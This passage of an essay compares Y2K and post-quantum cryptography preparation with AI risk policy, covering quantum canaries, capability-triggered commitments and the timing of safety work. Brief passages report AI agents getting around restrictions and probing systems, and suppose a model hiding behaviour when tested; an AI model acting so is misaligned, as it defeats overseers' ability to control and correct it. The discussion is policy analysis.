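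The two-month delay is a compromise between giving owners time to move their coins and giving an attacker time to build a bigger quantum computer. Sattath and Wyborski estimate that moving every coin at risk of becoming unspendable would take less than a week of the network's capacity, and they allow ten times as long in case everybody rushes at once. Such a short delay can work only because the network could install the new rules years earlier and leave them switched off.

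The bounty is meant to encourage the first team that can solve the puzzle to reveal it. Suppose a team could solve the puzzle in January 2031 and steal coins a year later. If it claims the bounty immediately, the network locks the vulnerable coins in March 2031, long before the team can steal any. If it waits until November, it can collect the bounty and then steal coins in January 2032, just before the lock. Waiting is risky if a rival could solve the puzzle by mid-2031, so the team has good reason to claim early, which warns everyone. But if the nearest rival is two years behind, the team can safely take both the bounty and the coins.

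Sattath and Wyborski acknowledge that this analysis assumes each team knows exactly what the other can do. It also assumes both want money. *If the Quantum Canary Sings, It's Too Late*, a 2026 blog post, points out that an intelligence service would probably give up $1.4 billion to keep reading other countries' messages. The post's author sits on the board of Project Eleven, a company that helps cryptocurrencies prepare for quantum attacks, and so has an interest in early action.

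Ordinary computers have already broken elliptic-curve keys of about 117 bits. A team that claims to have broken a shorter key with a quantum computer could therefore have found the answer on an ordinary one and built it into the circuit, deliberately or by mistake. Craig Gidney described this error as "you got the right answer for the wrong reason", and a recent prize for breaking a 15-bit key drew the same objection.

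The first convincing demonstration would therefore need to break a key of roughly 120 bits, while Bitcoin uses 256-bit keys. The longer key is hundreds of billions of billions of times harder for an ordinary computer to break, but a quantum computer would need only about ten times as many operations and a little over twice as many logical qubits. The post concludes that the full attack might follow the demonstration within months, whereas Bitcoin needs years to change.

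This is a strong argument against waiting unprepared, but a weaker one against the canary. If doubling the number of logical qubits took even one year, a network that needed two months to switch would have plenty of time, but one that had only started to discuss new signatures would not.

Babbush and colleagues doubt that the lead time would be even that long. They think that quantum computing advances in jumps, as engineers overcome obstacles such as connecting separate modules, and that a team that has overcome all of them could break a 256-bit key soon after a 32-bit key. They also expect laboratories to publish less as they get closer. In their view, a public break of a 32-bit key could mean that PQC adoption "has already failed", and the first sign of a CRQC may be a theft on a blockchain.

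Even a theft might not be recognisable as a quantum attack, because a forged signature looks exactly like a real one. An attacker could empty one large wallet and let people blame an ordinary hack. Or, as the blog post suggests, they could quietly compute the private keys of tens of thousands of old wallets, then spend from all of them within about an hour.

This possibility of hidden attacks is one reason that *BIP 361* (Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2026), a draft proposal for changing Bitcoin, uses a timetable. About three years after the network activates the plan, nobody could send coins to quantum-vulnerable addresses. Two years after that, the network would accept the old signatures only with extra proof of ownership. For example, owners could prove that they know the secret seed from which most wallets made since 2012 derive their keys. A quantum attacker would be very unlikely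 to know that seed.

But the five years begin only when the network activates the plan, and no date is set for that. Activation can't happen until Bitcoin has a post-quantum signature scheme, which the draft still lists as to be decided. If activation came in 2028, the last step would come in 2033. Pierre-Luc Dallaire-Demers, who co-wrote the proposal, thinks a CRQC could first appear in a window that ends that year.

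The best argument for delaying new signatures is that they bring risks of their own. *Quantum computing and blockchains*, an article by a16z crypto, another investor, argues that bugs will be a greater danger than quantum computers for years. Attackers have already recovered secret keys from some versions of Falcon by observing side effects such as computation time. The article dates from around December 2025, before the large reductions in the estimates for breaking elliptic curves, and describes even ten years as an ambitious timetable for a CRQC. It still recommends that Bitcoin begin planning immediately, because reaching agreement and moving the coins will take years.

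### Thresholds for dangerous AI models

AI companies adopted capability triggers in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, calls them if-then commitments in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a specified dangerous capability, called a tripwire, the company must delay releasing or developing the model until specified safeguards are in place.

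In Karnofsky's main example, the tripwire is a model that could guide a person without expert knowledge through making a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests a fairly exact threshold, at which someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months would have more than a 10% chance of success with the model's help. Once a model crossed that threshold, the company could release it only in a form that reliably refused such help. The company would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who stole them could remove the refusals.

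An AI company has an advantage over a bank waiting for a CRQC because it can test the dangerous system before anyone else has it. If the safeguards need another year, the company can create that lead time by holding the model back. But a pause does not delay a rival's model, and it depends on tests that detect the capability.

Those tests are hard to design. A company can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so most tests use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that fails them is probably not dangerous, but if it passes, experts need slower and more expensive experiments to find out whether it is. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, which means acting when a model seems close to the tripwire instead of waiting for proof. A wider buffer gives more warning but causes more false alarms.

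Commitments tied to capability triggers appeal to people who disagree about timing. Someone who expects dangerous AI models soon can expect safeguards soon, while someone who thinks such models are decades away agrees to little more than tests. Mandates with fixed dates lack this advantage, since even someone who thinks the threat is distant has to comply by 2030.

Anthropic (2026) published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The previous version had required specific safeguards at each capability level. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the revision the most significant so far. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the company dropped its core commitment to pause development if suitable safeguards were not ready.

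Anthropic argued that if one company stops and the others continue, the most capable models will come from companies that take fewer precautions. Karnofsky had raised this problem in 2024 and suggested an escape clause that would let a company abandon its commitments if a less careful rival was close to overtaking it. By 2026 he had joined Anthropic and supported the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that achieving a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He had hoped, among other things, that they would become a minimum standard for regulation.

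A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that Anthropic employees never described the old commitment as depending on what other companies did, and that Anthropic could have stated that condition directly in the policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, treats the change as a question of trust. The competition argument may be correct, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023. If a company adds an exception only when a commitment starts to be a burden, outsiders have less reason to rely on its next commitment.

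OpenAI's experience shows how a threshold can change a company's work without stopping it entirely. Under its 2024 framework, as Karnofsky describes it, OpenAI would pause development if a model remained at the "critical" level even with safeguards. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level in cyber security. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. This was a buffer in Karnofsky's sense, since the company acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the critical level.

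OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the model as Critical on 1 September, and the company began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with hacking, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. Karnofsky was describing the 2024 rules, so the release did not necessarily break those in force two years later, but it shows that a Critical classification does not always lead to a long halt.

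OpenAI's broader pause later that month was a response to what its agents had done, not to a new capability level. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India link the pause to different incidents, but in both accounts the agents had got around restrictions or probed systems they should have left alone.

The lead time was also short. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cyber security in February 2026, and the next level, Critical, came less than seven months later. A company that began building safeguards for Critical only after reaching High would have had only that time to finish them.

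People can also fail to agree on any trigger in advance. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, lists conditions for a pause that somebody might have written in 2020, such as a model appearing deceptive or pretending to share its developers' goals. The post argues that models have since met or nearly met every condition, so companies should pause now. Choosing the conditions afterwards makes it easy to pick ones that models have met, and "appears deceptive" could cover a trivial case in a laboratory. The post still shows why a commitment needs to specify the test, the result that counts and who decides.

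### When lawmakers move the date

A law with a fixed date avoids arguments about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but lawmakers can postpone the date. The European Union AI Act's main duties for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, were to follow a year later.

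An amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It postponed the two deadlines by 16 and 12 months, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

A practical reason for waiting was that companies still lacked many of the technical standards they needed to show compliance. The European Commission had at first proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the two new dates. That trigger would have depended on the readiness of the defence, not on the danger. Such a trigger can prevent rushed work, but it also gives anyone who would benefit from later duties a reason to delay the standards.

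Postponing a deadline can discourage companies from preparing for the new one, even when the reason for the delay is good. When the deadline moved from August 2026 to December 2027, a company that had prepared for the first date had spent money earlier than it needed to, while one that had bet on a delay had saved some. Both will remember this when they decide how early to prepare for the new date. Y2K managers never had this problem, because no legislature could postpone 1 January 2000.

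Fixed dates have a major advantage over capability triggers because they work even when nobody detects the threat in advance. An agency that switches to post-quantum cryptography by a 2030 deadline protects its later traffic from a secret quantum computer as well as from a public one. Fixed dates also don't require people to agree first on what a laboratory result means.

### Preparing by a date and switching on a signal

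An organisation can also do the slow work by a fixed date and leave only the final switch to a trigger. To extend the earlier example, suppose preparation costs 0.3 and the switch after a signal costs another 0.8. Preparation makes the switch faster, so the chance of enough warning rises from 70% to 90%. The table gives the expected total cost.

| Chance that the threat arrives | Act now | Wait unprepared | Prepare, then wait |
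|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 20% | 1 | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 1 | 3.53 | 1.66 |

Preparing and then waiting is the cheapest choice at 10% and 20%, but at 50% it is better to finish now. This result assumes that preparation makes the warning more likely to be long enough. It often will for signatures, where only the switching time, Y, matters. It helps much less with long-lived secrets, because the insurer that cut its switch to two years would still need a 12-year warning. New encryption should therefore have a fixed date, and triggers are a serious option only for signatures.

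Sattath and Wyborski's plan is a combination of this kind. The rules would be installed early and the canary would switch them on automatically, so nobody would have to call a meeting, and nobody could quietly weaken the rules when the time came. An AI company's commitment has no such mechanism, and the company's managers both interpret the test and control the policy.

Paradigm describes a step that individual holders of the earliest bitcoins could take today, without changing Bitcoin or recording anything on the blockchain. It might let them keep access to their coins if the network later stopped accepting the old signatures. A cut-off would then be less unfair to owners who had taken the step, though the step can't help anyone who has lost their keys.

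Another way to combine a date with a trigger is to act on whichever comes first. Bitcoin could adopt the five-year timetable in BIP 361 and add a canary that would bring the last step forward if triggered. If the first owner of a CRQC kept it secret, the date would still apply. The main extra risk is a false alarm. Sattath and Wyborski warn that choosing a curve weak enough for an early quantum computer to break but strong enough to resist ordinary computers is difficult, and they had not yet chosen one.

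For AI, Karnofsky suggests that companies forecast when their models will reach a tripwire and plan hiring and security work backwards from that year. This gives the safeguards a target date, even though the commitment has none. Transformer's *What would evidence based AI policy* describes a similar blueprint for governments, which matches possible future conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. Lawmakers could then debate each response before they needed it. They would still have to pay for inspectors, tests and secure facilities in advance, because a response that takes three years to build would not be ready in time if work began seven months before the danger.

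## What the two cases suggest for preparing for transformative AI

Some people cite Y2K as a success worth repeating when they argue for more preparation for transformative AI, while others cite it as a false alarm. Hardly anyone seems to have used post-quantum cryptography as a model, although its deadline, like that of transformative AI, is unknown.

*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that comments on Thomas's lecture, is one of the most direct comparisons of Y2K with AI. (Alignment means making AI systems do what people intend.) The post presents Y2K as a case in which humanity cooperated to prevent a disaster, and discusses why the same did not happen with Covid. The suggested reasons are that, for Y2K, specialists did most of the work, the job had an end date, repaired systems stayed repaired, and anyone could see the consequences of doing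 nothing by changing the date on a test machine. One reader thought this last reason must have been decisive.

Most of these reasons also made Y2K easier to prepare for than transformative AI. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, a safeguard that works on one model may fail on the next, and no simple test shows what will happen if a company does nothing. The paper also praises the International Y2K Cooperation Center, but it opened only in 1999, after American organisations had done most of their spending.

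Other writers use Y2K differently. Noonan's late 2023 column, *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, urges people to focus on AI "as if this is Y2K, only real", which implies that the original danger was imaginary. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, questions the attention people pay to the most disastrous AI scenarios. A personal blog post, Bryan's *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K* (2026), lists differences, including that nobody wanted the two-digit fault, whereas AI companies are deliberately making their systems more capable.

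Writers on quantum computing also tend to look back to Y2K. Weldon (2025) reports the view, in *Full-Scale Quantum Computing May Be Years Away. Risk Mitigation Can't Wait*, that the quantum threat is like Y2K "but with far more severe consequences". According to *The historical parallels*, another LessWrong post, the AI field has few large studies of lessons from earlier technologies, so the lack of work on PQC is not unusual.

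*Examples of early action on risks*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes a search for closer precedents. These were cases in which people acted many years ahead against an unfamiliar danger that few leading scientists worried about. The solution also had to be useful for little else, and people had to get it right without much feedback. Neither Y2K nor PQC fits well. Most Y2K work started late, and teams could test each system as they went. PQC research started early, but attacks gave cryptographers constant feedback, and work on lattices had other uses. If AI safety resembles the cases AI Impacts was looking for, it is a harder problem than either Y2K or PQC.

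### How long each stage took

The table compares the two efforts. Y2K had no real equivalent of the PQCrypto workshops, so the table uses the first joint meeting of US federal officials instead.

| Stage | Y2K | Post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| First clear published warning | 1979, Bemer's article | 1994, Shor's algorithm |
| First dedicated venue | 1995, meeting of federal officials | 2006, PQCrypto |
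| Official programme | 1997, quarterly reports from US agencies | 2012, NIST's project |
| Usable solution | Before the warning, four-digit years in COBOL | 2024, NIST's first standards |
| Completed deployment | 1999, critical US federal systems | 2035, the main US target |
| Warning to completion | 20 years | 41 years, if the US meets its target |

Some of these dates are debatable. Counting from Bemer's brief 1971 note would add eight years to the Y2K timeline, and Cloudflare was already using an early version of PQC in 2022. But different dates would not change the pattern. Officials took 16 of Y2K's 20 years to hold a joint meeting, and most of the work then took less than three years. PQC has had long delays at every stage, partly because researchers had to develop practical solutions.

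AI forecasts leave less time than PQC has needed. The table uses figures that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's future, collected in *Broad Timelines* (2026). Each forecaster describes a different capability, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

| Forecaster | Capability | Median date | Years left at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 2030 | 4 |
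| Dwarkesh Patel | Learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 2032 | 6 |
| Toby Ord | Could take over if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 12 |
| Ege Erdil | Does all remote work | 2045 | 19 |

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, sooner than the others did. The forecasters are also much less certain than a single date suggests. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance that his version will arrive after 2050, and Ord's 80% range runs from three to 100 years.

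Suppose AI safety is now where PQC was in 2012, when NIST started its project. At the same pace, the work would take another 23 years and finish after even Erdil's median date. If AI safety were instead where PQC was in 2024, with finished standards, the work would take about 11 more years. It would finish just in time for Ord's median date but seven years after Kokotajlo's.

The time needed for deployment has shrunk more under pressure than that of any other stage. US agencies raised the share of their critical systems ready for 2000 from 21% to 99.9% in 31 months. Post-quantum key establishment was used in about 2% of Cloudflare's connections at first, and 33 months later in 73% of those from people's browsers. In both cases engineers already had a solution, and suppliers could deliver it to many users at once.

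Even fast deployment took a lot of people and money. A reader of the LessWrong post suggested that Y2K was manageable because companies had three years to adjust their budgets and each system needed only days or weeks of work. Another replied with an example from Thomas's lecture, in which Deloitte had to hire an aircraft hangar, fill local hotels with consultants and buy hundreds of computers to repair General Motors' European systems.

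The early stages are harder to shorten. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment article warns that AI risk research could easily take decades to mature. It recommends investing heavily in that research while also putting imperfect safety practices into use early and improving them over time. That could save years, but only where early mistakes are small enough to correct.

### When to build a field and when to work directly

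When time is limited, the order of the work matters. Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that work aimed at a specific danger is usually more valuable when done later, because it is hard to tell far in advance which work will be useful. He called this problem nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that the systems eventually built work differently than expected, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

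Early work can go into methods that are not adopted. Multivariate schemes were the busiest line of research in post-quantum cryptography in 2006, but they led to none of NIST's first standards. Y2K teams also benefited from waiting when automatic tools cut the price of repairs.

But Ord identified several kinds of work that are worth more when people do them early:

- Course setting finds out whether a field is working on the right problem, so that people waste fewer years on the wrong one.
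- Self-improvement, such as training or better organisation, pays off in all later work.
- Growth brings in people and money. Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Work with "serial depth" has stages that must follow one another, like the floors of a skyscraper, so adding people at the end doesn't help much.

He was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew covered only a couple of years. PQC is a much longer example, because design, public attack, standards and products had to happen in sequence. Nearly ten years passed between NIST's call for proposals and the arrival of built-in hybrid key exchange in Java.

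Ord therefore recommended building the field first and concentrating on specific risks later. He allowed for some early research, partly to find out whether a risk was credible and partly to attract academics. In 2014, surveys suggested that human-level AI was about 25 to 35 years away. His median estimate is now 12 years away, so by the same reasoning more people should be doing direct work.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives another reason to do some direct work early. Each extra researcher will make more difference if AI arrives soon than if it arrives in fifty years, because fewer people will have had time to work on its safety.

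His model assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of success. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. An extra researcher-year therefore helps ten times as much when the total is 10 as when it is 100.

He multiplied three ratios to compare work on "soon" scenarios (AI within 20 years) with work on "later" ones (AI in 20 to 70 years). The numbers are median estimates from a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

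- AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive soon as later.
- Work done now was 1.5 times as relevant to the soon scenario, because people could foresee it more clearly.
- The later scenario would receive ten times as much work in total.

The result is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the soon scenario was worth about three times as much, even though the scenario was much less likely.

A second version assumed that work attracts more work, so that both efforts keep growing exponentially. The comparison then depends on how much work each scenario has already received, and the later one had received about three times as much. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later scenario about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two versions. The estimates also varied widely, and replacing the ten in the first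 version with the lowest estimate, 1.4, gives 0.46 and reverses that version's conclusion.

Ord's "soon" period ended in 2035, and that scenario now looks much more likely than it did in 2015, but it may also be less neglected. Ord wrote in 2026 that specialists were already hedging strongly against early AI and might even be betting on it, while governments and most academics were doing too little. Suppose both scenarios are now equally likely and will receive equal work. The first version then gives 1 × 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, and the advantage comes only from seeing the near future more clearly. The case for giving short timelines extra weight is therefore much stronger for a government that has done nothing than for a research group already preparing for 2028.

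Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note with tentative conclusions, recommends that researchers who can start immediately focus on the shorter end of a two-to-ten-year range. It recommends that funders focus on the longer end, because new projects take time to absorb large sums and funders may later be able to pay AI systems to do safety research. The note also estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Ten more years at those rates would multiply its resources by 2.6 to 9.3.

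Ord also argues that slow projects are worth starting even though AI may arrive before they finish. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. The same reasoning applies to founding a research field. PQCrypto's organisers couldn't know in 2006 whether they had ten years or fifty, and the people they brought together were useful either way.

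### Where the comparison breaks down

Y2K teams knew what a correct system had to do. The British standard defined it in only four rules, and a team could test a system against each one. Cryptographers had less certainty, but they could design schemes to resist Shor's algorithm and agree on what counted as a break. Anyone could attack the candidate schemes, and recovering a secret key proved that a scheme was broken.

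AI alignment has no agreed specification. People disagree about what a system should do in unusual situations, and a system's good behaviour in a test doesn't prove it will behave well with more power. It is also hard to choose between two safety methods if neither has failed yet and nobody agrees on what a convincing attack would look like.

NIST's open contest could still be a useful template for narrower questions. Companies could publish a safeguard meant to stop an AI model from helping to make weapons, and reward outsiders who get past it. They could also develop several kinds of safeguard in case one fails, as NIST did by drawing on several mathematical families. But review can miss flaws, and SIKE passed three rounds of it before anyone broke the scheme. An AI system, unlike an encryption scheme, might also recognise that it is being tested and hide behaviour that its developers would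 want to correct.

The systems may also get around their safeguards, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. One response is to design safeguards that work even if the system is untrustworthy. Forethought describes using weaker, trusted models to monitor and constrain stronger ones, but expects this to work less well if capabilities increase quickly. Like cryptography, this approach assumes an opponent, but here the opponent is part of the system that developers want to use.

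AI developers also face different incentives from the banks that prepared for Y2K. According to BloombergQuint's *Y2K Lessons in Crisis Management for the Coronavirus Era*, US federal regulators barred financial institutions from installing new systems between September 1999 and April 2000. This hurt companies that sold such systems, but it kept banks focused on repairs. The freeze covered competing banks equally and had an end date. An AI company that pauses alone has neither advantage, and it would have to hold back the product it hopes to sell.

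PQC is closer to AI than Y2K is in this respect, because Google is both developing quantum computers and replacing the encryption they threaten. But a bank can finish migrating to the new encryption whether or not Google slows down, and it has no similar way to make someone else's AI model safe.

Some preparation for AI doesn't depend on the developers or on solving alignment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends adapting society to reduce the harm a given AI capability can do. For AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure, this could mean better detection of intruders, tools that find and repair software flaws, backup power for hospitals, and drills for restarting an electricity grid. Much of this resembles Y2K contingency planning, and organisations already know how to do it.

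Adaptation can be slow too. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its dangers. They want AI companies to release powerful models in stages, to give everyone else time to prepare. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* also supports preparation, though it expects AI's effects on society to be slow and rejects the idea that AI will determine its own future. It favours resilience over drastic measures that could do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

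### What AI labour might speed up

AI may also speed up preparation, since it can already write software and search for weaknesses in encryption. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. If so, people could leave some problems until AI can help solve them.

The gain depends on which stages AI can speed up. NIST's process took 11 months for design, 56 months for public attack and selection, and 25 months for writing and approving standards. If AI had made the first two stages five times faster, NIST would have finished in about three years and two months instead of seven years and eight months. But deployment would still take more than 11 years, the time from the standards' actual publication to the end of 2035. The total time from NIST's call for proposals to the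 end of deployment would fall only from 19 years to about 14 and a half.

AI could also help with deployment by listing old systems and rewriting their software, but it can't easily get industrial controllers replaced sooner or make a legislature approve a budget. People also have to check the results, and checking can take longer than finding them, as it did with Anthropic's attack on weakened AES. For alignment, checking is especially hard because the system doing the safety research may be untrustworthy.

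The same AI labour could speed up the development of more dangerous systems. If it made safety research and AI development both five times faster, twenty years of work on each would take four years, but governments and voters would have only those four years to respond. Safety research would advance relative to development only if AI sped it up more or if it received a larger share of the labour. Companies could commit computing power to safety research in advance, but they would have to keep that commitment even when a rival was using all its computing power to get ahead.

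Leaving everything until AI can help is therefore risky. Governments could postpone detailed technical work that better tools would make easy, but they should start early on work that depends on people, such as training inspectors and passing laws.

### The charge of crying wolf

Warning about a possible danger is different from predicting that it will arrive in a particular year. That is part of the answer to the accusation, which people who warn about AI often hear, that they are crying wolf because new models keep arriving without a catastrophe. In Kokotajlo's forecast, 2028 is the single most likely year for the AI he describes to arrive, but there is only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. On his own figures, 2028 will probably pass without it.

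Someone who remembered only the year would still think he had been wrong. Ord expects this to happen in 2027 because of *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote. It was meant as an illustration, but many news organisations reported it as a firm prediction. Ord thinks most people treat a named year as the moment they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

Cotton-Barratt saw how this could discourage people from preparing for early AI. Suppose there really is a 1% chance that it arrives soon. If it doesn't, people looking back will usually think the chance was effectively zero. A researcher who spent twenty years preparing would seem to have wasted them, even if the decision to prepare was sensible.

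But sceptics have reason to distrust warnings with no date. Someone who gives a wide enough range of dates can keep warning for decades without being wrong, and Bryan complains that AI risk is perpetually "five years away". Forecasters can partly answer this by publishing probabilities for specific capabilities and years, as Kokotajlo does, so that others can score them. They should also lower their estimates when progress is slower than they expected, and admit when their proposals prove too strict.

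A loss of trust would do more harm with AI than it did with Y2K. Y2K campaigners needed people to believe them only until 1 January 2000, and most of the ridicule came after the repairs. People who warn about AI may have to stay credible through many uneventful years before the danger arrives. Ord worries that if transformative AI comes in 2035, people working on its risks may have already lost influence. Exaggerating the danger to get quick action, as some people did before 2000, could weaken the response when it is most needed.
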